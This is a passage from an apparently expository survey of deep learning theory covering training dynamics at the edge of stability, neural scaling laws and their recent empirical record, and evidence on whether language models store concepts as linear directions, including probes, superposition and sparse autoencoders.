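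In a real network, the curvature changes during training. Researchers call the largest curvature in any direction the sharpness. In the two-parameter example with α = 1 and a single training input x = 1, the linear model has sharpness 2 throughout, but the real network has sharpness 8 at its solution. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, show a typical case, an image transformer trained with η = 0.01. Its sharpness rose to 2/η = 200 at around step 2,900. The parameters then oscillated more and more widely and the loss went up, as the quadratic model predicts. But training did not diverge, and the sharpness suddenly dropped below 200, the oscillations died down, and the cycle began again. For the rest of training the sharpness stayed near 2/η, a regime called the edge of stability, while the loss fell over the long run.

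The explanation, which Cohen and colleagues credit to earlier work by Damian and others, needs one more term than the quadratic approximation has. Let w̄ be the centre of the oscillation, u the sharpest direction, and x the current displacement along it. The gradient of the loss L is then approximately

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w̄).

The second term drives the oscillation. The third term points in the direction in which sharpness increases fastest, so gradient descent, which moves against the gradient, reduces the sharpness. This effect grows with x², so it is negligible at first but becomes strong enough to correct the instability once the oscillation is large.

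Following each oscillation is difficult, and with several unstable directions the motion is often chaotic. Cohen and colleagues average over it instead. The average of x is zero, so the second term disappears, but the average of x², written σ², is not. The averaged parameters follow

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S].

While the sharpness is at 2/η and would otherwise keep rising, only σ² = −2(∇S·∇L)/|∇S|² holds it there. This value determines the whole equation, called a central flow. The loss never increases along this path, but the oscillation adds about σ²/η to the average loss that an engineer sees. The equation also separates the learning rate's effect on the speed of training from its effect on the maximum sharpness of the region that training can pass through.

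Cohen and colleagues tested central flows on six architectures and found that they closely predicted the averaged loss curves, the path of the parameters and the size of the oscillations. But the derivation is not a proof, and the tests used small networks trained on all their data at every step, whereas large models use a random batch. The predictions also get worse at high learning rates and with ReLU, whose kink doesn't suit an argument based on smooth derivatives. The theory also doesn't explain why sharpness rises. Researchers have proved that sharpness rises in deep linear networks, but Simon and colleagues list the general case as an open problem.

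### Fine-tuning as a nearly linear problem

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a new task. It usually moves the parameters only a little, so a linear approximation around the pretrained values is more plausible than one around random values. The features may also be much better, because the kernel is built from what the network learned in its first, possibly rich, phase of training. Keeping those features fixed therefore hurts performance less.

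In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) add a penalty of (λ/2)|θ − θ₀|² to the loss, where θ₀ is now the pretrained model. They prove that after training for time t, the parameters have moved at most a constant times (1 − e^(−λt))/λ, so they never move farther than that constant divided by λ. They also bound how far the fine-tuned model's outputs can differ from those of its linear approximation, but this bound keeps growing with training time even when the penalty is very strong. In experiments with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes each matrix only by a low-rank update, the spectrum of the kernel correlated strongly with how well the model adapted. Engineers could compute this spectrum before fine-tuning and use it to choose which layers to train.

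These results show that a penalty can keep fine-tuning close to linear, but not that ordinary fine-tuning is linear. Too strong a penalty also hurts performance. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues note that Malladi and others found kernel behaviour in language models only under certain conditions, including a prompt that describes the task. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports a further check of lazy behaviour, on the language model LLaMA-3-8B. The evidence supports measuring near-linearity for each fine-tuning task before relying on it.

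### Finite networks as approximations to infinite ones

Infinite-width theory is relevant to real models only if large finite networks resemble infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call the general form of this belief the Discretization Hypothesis. It treats a real network as a coarse version of an infinite one, much as an airflow simulation divides space into a grid. Width corresponds to space and depth to time. On this view, making a network larger improves it mainly by reducing the approximation error, as a finer grid does in the simulation.

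Nobody has proved the hypothesis or even stated it precisely, though many theorists rely on it. *Tensor Programs V* offers some support, since under μP wider models did better throughout training. Simon and colleagues say the hypothesis would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size that engineers can't obtain in any other way.

Another difficulty is that a network has more than one infinite limit. Width alone has a lazy limit and a rich one. For depth, in networks where each layer adds its output to a running total, dividing each contribution by the depth makes the total change smoothly from layer to layer, while dividing by the square root of the depth makes it wander randomly. These two depth limits give qualitatively different solutions in transformers, and it isn't clear which matters more. The order in which limits are taken can also matter. With a fixed data set, an infinitely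 large network can fit every training example, so theorists can't use this limit to study how loss depends on model size. They probably have to let the data and the number of parameters grow together.

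## Why loss falls as a power law with size

A language model's loss falls roughly as a power law as its parameters and training data increase. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in size reduces the loss by the same percentage, whatever the starting size. Engineers use these relationships, called scaling laws, to plan training runs. Linear models can explain why the curve has this shape, but they have been much less successful at predicting how steep it is.

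Language models read and predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). A probability of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.92, and 0.5 gives 0.69.

### The measured laws

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss L of language models with N parameters, trained on D tokens, to the formula

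L = [(N_c/N)^(α/β) + D_c/D]^β.

N_c, D_c, α and β are constants that come from the fit. With unlimited data, the second term vanishes and the loss is (N_c/N)^α. Hoffmann and colleagues used a simpler sum in 2022, often called the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and the data set become, because text is partly unpredictable. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted this formula to Hoffmann and colleagues' data and found E = 1.82, A = 478, B = 2,144, α = 0.347 and β = 0.367. With those constants, the formula gives these losses:

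| Parameters | Tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.36 | 0.35 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 0.16 | 0.35 | 2.33 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.16 | 0.15 | 2.13 |

With 20 billion tokens, no number of parameters can bring the loss below 2.17. Parameters and data therefore have to grow together, and the formula gives the best proportions. Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations. For a fixed C, the loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β, because a small shift from data to parameters then barely changes the loss. So N should grow as C^0.51 and D as C^0.49, and the reducible loss L − E then falls as about C^−0.18. With a hundred times more compute, a model should have about ten times more parameters and train on about ten times more data, which cuts the reducible loss by 56%.

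Kaplan and colleagues had reached a different conclusion, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. By their figures, a hundred times more compute should go into 29 times more parameters but only 3.5 times more data. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced both results using transformers with only two layers. The difference came largely from whether N includes the embedding parameters, which store a vector for each token. These parameters make up a larger share of small models than of large ones, so leaving them out changes how fast N appears to grow with compute.

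The exponents also depend on how researchers fit them. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted six models from Pythia, a series of open language models, leaving out the constant E changed the exponent for model size by a factor of almost two. When they fitted each model size in Hoffmann and colleagues' data separately, the data exponent β mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, so using a single value for all sizes is a simplification. In nearly all their fits, the exponent also depended on the range of points they included. This matters because engineers use these laws to extrapolate far beyond the models they have trained.

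### A power law from linear regression

Linear regression gives the simplest derivation of such a law. Suppose the data split into modes, ordered from strongest to weakest, and that missing mode k adds k^−(1+α) to the squared error. Suppose also that a model of size N captures the first N modes perfectly and none of the others. Its loss is then the sum over the modes it misses, which an integral approximates well:

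L(N) = (N + 1)^−(1+α) + (N + 2)^−(1+α) + … ≈ N^−α/α.

With α = 0.5, the loss is 0.2 at N = 100 and 0.02 at N = 10,000. Another hundredfold increase in size would reduce it to 0.002.

The scanned image that Austin cleaned up had only three real modes, so a fourth added nothing useful. Here the spectrum has no such cutoff, so each increase in size captures something more, though less each time. The loss follows a power law only because the spectrum does. If each mode contributed half as much as the one before, the loss would be proportional to 2^−N, and ten modes would reduce it to less than 0.1% of its value with no modes.

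Barkeshli and colleagues note that natural images do have power-law spectra and that word frequencies follow Zipf's law, another power law. The other assumption, that a model captures the strongest modes first, holds for a deep linear network trained on whitened inputs if N is the number of hidden neurons, but it is only a guess for a transformer.

### Training time and limited data

The basic derivation assumes unlimited training. In a linearised network, the error along a mode of strength λ shrinks as e^(−λt), so by time t the network has learned roughly the modes with strengths above 1/t. If the strengths also fall as k^−(1+α), the learned modes are roughly the first t^(1/(1+α)), and the remaining loss is proportional to t^(−α/(1+α)).

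With α = 0.5, a model with 100 modes takes a training time of about 1,000 to learn them all, and a model with 10,000 modes takes about 1,000,000. Reducing the loss tenfold takes a model 100 times larger and training 1,000 times longer. If compute C is size multiplied by time, that is 100,000 times more compute, so the loss falls as C^−0.2, a much smaller exponent than the 0.5 for size. As compute grows, training time should grow faster than size. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan analysed the dynamics of this kind of model in 2024.

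The error also depends on the amount of training data. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, analyzes linear regression with d parameters, D training examples and a power-law spectrum. While D is smaller than d, more examples reveal more of the weak modes, and the error falls as D^−α. Once D is much larger than d, the remaining error comes from random noise in the training answers, which averages out as examples are added, so the error falls as d/D. With α = 0.5, halving the error takes four times as much data in the first case but only twice as much in the second. Near D = d, the error can rise sharply because the model has just enough parameters to reproduce all the noise.

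Bahri and colleagues call the 1/D behaviour variance-limited. It can occur without a power law in the data, so an exponent close to 1 is little evidence about the spectrum. In 2022, Maloney, Roberts and Sully solved a related model that uses random features instead of the ideal first N modes.

These models all keep their features fixed, whereas the features of real networks change during training. Simon and colleagues say that linearised models capture scaling laws, but they also cite a 2025 study by Bordelon and colleagues in which nonlinear feature learning improved the scaling law. An exponent calculated from the kernel before training may therefore underestimate how fast loss falls.

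In preliminary experiments on transformers, Barkeshli and colleagues found that the exponent for model size was about 0.50 under μP, which keeps features changing at large widths, compared with 0.35 under the standard rules. With ten times more parameters, the size term would fall by 68% under μP and 55% under the standard rules. They think feature learning is a plausible reason for the difference, but the two sets of runs also differed in batch size and in the length of text the models saw.

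### Power laws from repeated attempts

Engineers can also use compute after training by letting a model attempt a problem many times and checking whether any attempt succeeds. The failure rate often falls as a power of the number of attempts k. This is surprising at first because, if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially.

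The power law comes from averaging over problems of different difficulty. A problem with success probability p has a (1 − p)^k chance of remaining unsolved after k independent attempts. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of that chance is exactly 1/(k + 1), so 9 attempts leave 10% of the problems unsolved and 99 attempts leave 1%. The easy problems are solved almost immediately, and the exponent depends on how many problems have a success probability close to zero.

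Levi's model connects this exponent to training. Each input has its own difficulty, which sets how widely its correct answers vary around their mean, and the model learns to predict that mean. With little training data, errors in the predicted mean add to the difficulty of many inputs, so extra attempts help slowly. More data steepens the curve until the exponent reaches a limit set by the inputs' own difficulty. Levi advises putting resources into training until the exponent is near this limit, and into extra attempts after that.

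Levi found the same pattern in simulations, in images that human labellers disagreed on, and in a task based on school mathematics problems. The analysis assumes that the checker never makes mistakes and that only the last layer of the network is trained, on top of fixed features. It also assumes that the k attempts come from the possible correct answers, while in practice they come from the model. Levi argues that this difference changes the constants but not the exponent.

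### Predicting an exponent from text

All of these derivations need the spectrum as an input to produce a power law. Predicting the exponent of a real language model from measurements of its training text is a harder test. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) states that no earlier theory had done this quantitatively for any modern language model. Its own theory covers how loss falls with data when the model is large enough, and trained for long enough, that only the amount of data limits the loss.

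They start with the correlations between tokens that are n places apart. For each n, they build a matrix that shows how much more or less often each pair of tokens occurs at that distance than chance would predict. The operator norm of this matrix measures the strongest correlation, which falls as about n^−β. (This β describes the text and is unrelated to the one in the Chinchilla formula.) They also need to know how uncertain an ideal predictor remains about the next token after seeing the previous n tokens. This uncertainty approaches a limit H∞ as n grows, and the gap between the two shrinks as n^−γ.

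A sample of D tokens adds random noise of about 1/√D to each entry of the matrix. A network can therefore detect correlations at distance n only if n^−β is larger than D^−1/2, so the longest useful context is

n* ≈ D^(1/(2β)).

If the network quickly learns to make good use of everything within this distance, its remaining error comes from what lies beyond it:

L − H∞ ≈ (n*)^−γ = D^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. On this account, a hundred times more data makes the useful context about 14 times longer and reduces the loss above H∞ by 57%. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, they measured γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94, which gives an exponent of 0.141.

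Cagnetta and colleagues then trained transformers in the style of GPT-2 and LLaMA on different amounts of each text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within the margins of error. The fits used up to 10 of the first 12 points on TinyStories and all 8 points on WikiText. The theory also predicts how the loss at each context length depends on the amount of data. When they rescaled these loss curves with the measured β and γ, the curves fell approximately onto a single curve, which is a stricter test of the theory than matching one slope.

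The prediction still requires some trained models, because counting every long sequence of tokens is infeasible. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated γ from how the loss of well-trained models depends on context length. The estimates agreed across several architectures, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The exponents may hold only over the range tested, because the rescaling treats H∞ as negligible, and Barkeshli and colleagues' results for Pythia show how much such a constant can matter. In the experiments, the useful context reached a few tens of tokens, while current models can take in more than 100,000. The theory makes no prediction about model size or compute.

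This theory uses linear algebra to measure correlation, but it does not treat the network as linear. Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks, because the number of possible contexts grows too quickly with length for these methods to learn to use them fast enough. The most successful prediction of an exponent so far therefore depends on the network's ability to learn to use longer contexts quickly, which the solvable linear models lack.

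### Power laws without power-law data

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether loss can follow a power law when the data contain none. They built a random graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 connections, and generated sequences by stepping from each node to a randomly chosen neighbour. Two-layer transformers learned to predict the next node. Neither the graph nor the sequences contain a power law, but the loss still fell as a power law as the models and the data grew. A power law fitted the results better than an exponential curve, with about 7 times less squared error for model size and 24 times less for data.

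They next moved from this artificial task towards real language. The simplest text came from a bigram model, which chooses each token by looking only at the one before it. Small transformers trained on real text generated the intermediate data sets. The average exponents for two-layer transformers under μP were as follows:

| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
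| Random walks on a random graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text from a bigram model | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The exponent for model size halves from the bigram text to the real text, so it depends on the structure of the data. Most of the change happens in one step, when each token starts to depend on more than the one before it. The last two values are practically the same, given the spread between runs.

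A power-law spectrum is enough to produce a scaling law in linear regression, but a transformer can follow a scaling law without one. The spectral explanation might still apply in a modified form. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that power laws could develop in the network's activations during training, though they have not yet tested this. Other researchers derive scaling laws from feature superposition or from discrete skills that differ in frequency.

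Barkeshli and colleagues also suggest that larger networks may do better because they are easier to train. In the regression derivation, a small model does worse because it lacks the capacity to represent the weak modes. But small networks can often represent a better solution than the one training finds. If so, the power law for model size depends partly on the optimiser, and it might even disappear with the best possible training method for each size. The random-graph results are consistent with this explanation, since they needed careful tuning of the learning rate, but the results on real text were less sensitive to it.

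### The acceleration of 2026

A scaling law describes how loss changes when engineers enlarge a model but keep the same kind of data, architecture and training method. Companies change all three from year to year. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of loss after pretraining for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the main phase of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. OpenAI tested all 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it kept out of training.

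GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The typical probability given to the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

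If compute grows by the same factor every year, a scaling law with fixed constants predicts that the yearly improvement shrinks, because each year removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss. For compute alone to make the decline seven times steeper, the logarithm of compute would have to grow more than seven times as fast, whatever the exponent. Pretraining compute that had been growing fourfold a year would now have to grow more than 16,000-fold a year, or a little over sixfold if it had been growing by 30% a year.

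The second case may be closer to what happened. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and could apply two years of research and accumulated computing power at once. gw treats this as the default explanation, though not a certain one. It is consistent with the record of loss over time. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

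Changing the training recipe can have as large an effect as changing scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of the public data sets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data helped as much as 12 times more compute, and better model designs helped as much as 3.7 times more. They compared benchmark scores because losses are hard to compare between models trained on different data.

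OpenAI's record shows loss by date, so it cannot separate these causes. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help distinguish progress along one curve from a move to a lower one. Part of the change could come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects the loss per token, and that the test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact, though Don't Worry About the Vase doubts it.

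The acceleration is consistent with the scaling laws, which apply to a fixed training recipe, but it limits their use in forecasting, because a law fitted to one recipe cannot predict when researchers will find a better one. Even an accurate forecast of the loss would not be enough to predict what a model can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve. He points out that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Pachocki reports that the model with a loss of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, but the formulas do not connect that loss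 to that ability.

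## Whether concepts are stored as directions

A network can compute a highly nonlinear function from input to output and still store concepts almost linearly. The AI researcher Beren argued for this in the blog post *DL models are secretly linear* (April 2023), also posted on the forum LessWrong as *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*. On this view, adding two activation vectors combines the concepts they represent, and lengthening a vector along one direction strengthens the concept that direction represents.

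Beren called the idea speculative and the evidence circumstantial. Much of the evidence is that simple operations work better than one would expect in a strongly nonlinear system. For example, moving along one direction in the internal space of an image generator adds sunglasses to a face, and researchers can often remove a concept from a model by deleting a linear subspace. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion also merge models by averaging their weights, but this concerns linearity in the parameters and is weak evidence about how activations store concepts.

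One commenter objected that the idea should be easy to test by comparing f(x + y) with f(x) + f(y) on real inputs, and called the circumstantial evidence "a big non sequitur". Beren replied that the input–output map is clearly nonlinear and that the claim concerns only the internal space. This answers the objection but makes the claim harder to test, because someone must first specify which activations and concepts to examine. Another commenter cited concept-erasure experiments, which found that the encodings of concepts have nonlinear components. Beren's "completely uncalibrated" guess was that feature representations are about 90% linear. According to the post, its argument could also fail if researchers keep finding linear features only because those are the ones they can recognise.

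*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* separates three versions of the claim. The strong version is that networks represent all their features as directions, and the weak version is that they represent some of them this way. The causal version, from Park and colleagues, starts from pairs that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". It requires that the differences between such pairs lie in a shared subspace, that a linear function of the activations can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it.

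A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version can't be refuted this way because it applies only to some features, and its defenders can always reply that the counterexample isn't one of them. The causal version is more precise but covers fewer features, because it relies on pairing a concept with its opposite, and a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge has no natural opposite.

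### Reading a game board from activations

The usual test is a linear probe, a linear classifier that researchers train to predict a feature from a layer's activations. They keep the probe simple because a more powerful one could compute the feature itself. The best-known positive result looked like a counterexample at first. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, OthelloGPT, to predict legal moves in Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs they enclose. Although the training data contained only lists of moves, a nonlinear probe could recover the position of the discs from the activations, while linear probes did poorly.

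In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network with different labels. They labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of "black" or "white", and kept the label "empty".

| Probe | Accuracy at the earliest layer | Accuracy at the best layer |
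|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most likely state of each square gives 61.8% accuracy. A probe that recognised the empty squares, on average about half the board over a whole game, and guessed the colour of the rest would reach roughly 75%.

The gap between the two linear probes arises because a disc's colour is the product of two factors. The first is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and the second is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black if the product is +1 and white if it is −1. Multiplication is not linear, so a linear probe can't read the colour even if the network stores both factors as directions.

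A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. To test this, Nanda and colleagues added vectors to the activations to turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The change reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 from Li and colleagues' more complicated nonlinear editing. Making a square empty worked even better, with 0.02 errors. Late in the game, however, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, so the network probably has a second, simpler way of finding them.

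*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies for the "mine" and "yours" labels, and notes that the rules of Othello only require knowing which discs belong to which player. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout from them with up to 99% accuracy, this time without supervision.

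### More features than dimensions

If feature directions had to be perpendicular, a space with d dimensions could hold only d features. A language model's activations have a few thousand dimensions, and its text involves far more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, proposes that networks solve this problem by feature superposition, which means using directions that are not quite perpendicular. The toy model is

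h = Wx, y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The vector x lists the levels of n features, W compresses them into m dimensions, and Wᵀ produces estimates of the original levels. Training adjusts W and b to make y as close to x as possible. Before the bias and ReLU are applied, the estimates are WᵀWx. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls WᵀW the interference matrix, because its off-diagonal entries show how much each feature interferes with the estimates of the others.

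Suppose the network stores three features in a plane, along unit vectors 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two is cos 120° = −0.5. With no bias, the network recovers these values:

| Active features | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

ReLU removes the interference when only one feature is active. When two are active, each comes out at half its true level, and when all three are active, their vectors cancel. Packing features together is worthwhile only if they rarely occur together. If each feature is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, the average squared error is 0.0165. A network that stored two features along perpendicular directions and dropped the third would have an error of 0.1. If each feature is active half the time, packing gives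 a slightly larger error than dropping the third feature, 0.56 compared with 0.50.

Larger versions of the toy model combine both strategies. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a network that represents more than m features but fewer than n has to let their vectors overlap, and it still leaves out the remaining features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that more frequent features tend to be better represented. Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition was likely to occur in real networks, but they were much less certain that the geometric arrangements in their toy model would.

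*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calculates how many dimensions a layer needs to store m features if at most k are active at once. The number depends on how later layers read the features. If the decoder can be any nonlinear algorithm, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough, which is a classical result. If a linear probe has to read each feature with a small error, k² log m dimensions are enough and at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary, up to constant factors. In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the dimensions needed with nonlinear decoding and roughly quadruples them with linear decoding.

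The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random directions. For a million features with levels between −1 and 1, ten of them active, it requires about 22,000 dimensions to keep the reading error below 0.5. A trillion features would need twice as many dimensions, while twenty active features would need four times as many. These dimensions are enough even in the worst case, where all the interference has the same sign. For a typical input, positive and negative interference largely cancel, leaving about √(k/d), or 0.05 for ten active features in 4,096 dimensions. Giving each probe a bias and a ReLU doesn't substantially lower the number of dimensions required, although ReLU cleaned up the three-feature example.

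Garg and colleagues also show that a feature can have two directions, one for storing it and one for reading it. Suppose a network stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), which are only 45 degrees apart. The probe (1, −1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe (0, 1) gives 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy". Each probe avoids interference because it is perpendicular to the other feature's storage vector. A feature's storage and probe vectors can even be almost perpendicular to each other, so a direction that measures a concept well may be the wrong one to add when steering a model.

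### Dictionaries of directions

A probe can find only features that a researcher has thought of labelling. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for features without labels. It is a second network that takes an activation vector x and computes

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e), x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

The entries of f are called latents, and there are usually many more of them than x has dimensions. Each column of W_d is a direction in activation space, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training minimises

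|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reproduce. The second penalises large latents, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. A larger λ makes fewer latents active but leaves more of the activation unexplained. Templeton and colleagues found the best-known latent in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing it makes the model write more about the bridge.

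Even very large dictionaries seem to miss most features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah describes an SAE with 13 million features, including features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude can answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. Olah estimates that there are at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found, and suggests that the rarest may stay out of reach, like dark matter in astronomy.

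Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, modelled the benefit of a larger dictionary. If every feature is either on or off, N latents are best used to represent the N most frequent features, one each. If the frequency of the ith feature falls as i^−(1+α), the loss that a larger dictionary can still remove falls as N^−α. The same sum gives a scaling law in linear regression, with modes in place of features. The model assumes that one direction is enough for each feature.

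### Circles, helices and onions

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that are independent of each other or that never occur together. A feature made of latitude and longitude is reducible because the two can be treated as independent. Dog breeds are also reducible, because a dog has only one breed and so no two breeds occur together. Points on a circle form an irreducible feature, since knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

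Engels and colleagues grouped similar SAE directions and inspected each group. In GPT-2, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles. They also found circles of days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger model. Experiments that changed the activations indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for calendar arithmetic. A circle suits this task because the days repeat. Moving one day ahead is a rotation of about 51 degrees, so two steps from Saturday lead to Monday.

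*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a generalised helix, which combines a coordinate that grows with the number and others that go round in a circle. The paper proposes that the models add two numbers by combining their rotations. Since cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, this requires multiplication, so the addition is a nonlinear computation even though the helix lies in a linear subspace.

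Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) give a stronger counterexample in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time, to memorise and repeat sequences. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 hidden units, marked a token's position by the size of a vector rather than its direction. Similarly, the number 73 encodes a 7 and a 3, but no linear function can extract the last digit of every two-digit number. Networks with 128 or more units instead learned a separate linear subspace for each position, so in this task the larger networks fit the hypothesis better.

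Olah responded to Engels and colleagues in the same Anthropic update and conceded that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had mixed up the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah considers the second claim far more important. Linear behavior means that the vector for several features is the sum of their separate vectors, and that a feature's intensity corresponds to the length of its vector.

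A circle can meet both conditions. Each point on it lies on a ray from the origin, and moving outwards along Monday's ray means more of Monday. A probe along that ray gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and less for the other days, so a threshold can pick out Monday. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense. The onion code isn't linear in this sense, because lengthening a vector changes the position it represents.

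Olah suggested that if a model represented midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday on the circle of days, this would be some evidence that the feature is continuous. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a clock time to a sentence shifted the day's angle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a time-of-day direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

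When Gupta and colleagues moved an early layer's activation steadily around the circle, the output stayed nearly constant near each day and changed quickly in between. Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days mostly moved the activation along one day's ray towards the centre, reducing its distance from the centre by 21–27% when the uncertainty was evenly split. This fits Olah's picture of rays whose length represents intensity, but with seven separate rays instead of a continuous ring. Weekdays are a favourable case for finding separate rays because there are only seven of them, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

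Curved features could be a serious problem for SAEs. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle, larger SAEs kept reducing their loss by covering the circle with more latents, each active on a shorter arc. Suppose the loss on a curved feature falls as n^−β when the SAE uses n latents for it, and the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α). If β is smaller than α, a growing SAE reduces its loss more by adding latents to common curved features than by finding rare new ones. If all features behave this way, an SAE with N latents finds a number of features that grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times more latents find only five times more features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

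The loss would keep falling in this case, so a good scaling law for an SAE doesn't show that it is finding new features. But Michaud and colleagues don't know α or β for real models. They also found that the problem disappeared when the points varied in length as well as direction. The SAE then stopped after about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. Real features vary in intensity, as the weekday rays did. Michaud and colleagues consider this probably the strongest argument that curved features won't cause trouble in practice.

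### How training produces directions

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) derives exactly how a concept becomes a direction in a simple linear network. Each input shows a square or circle in red or blue. Subtracting the average activation for red circles from the average for red squares gives one vector for shape, and doing the same for blue objects gives another. The cosine of the angle between these vectors measures how close the network is to having a single direction for shape. If the cosine is 1, a shape probe trained on red objects also points in the right direction for blue ones.

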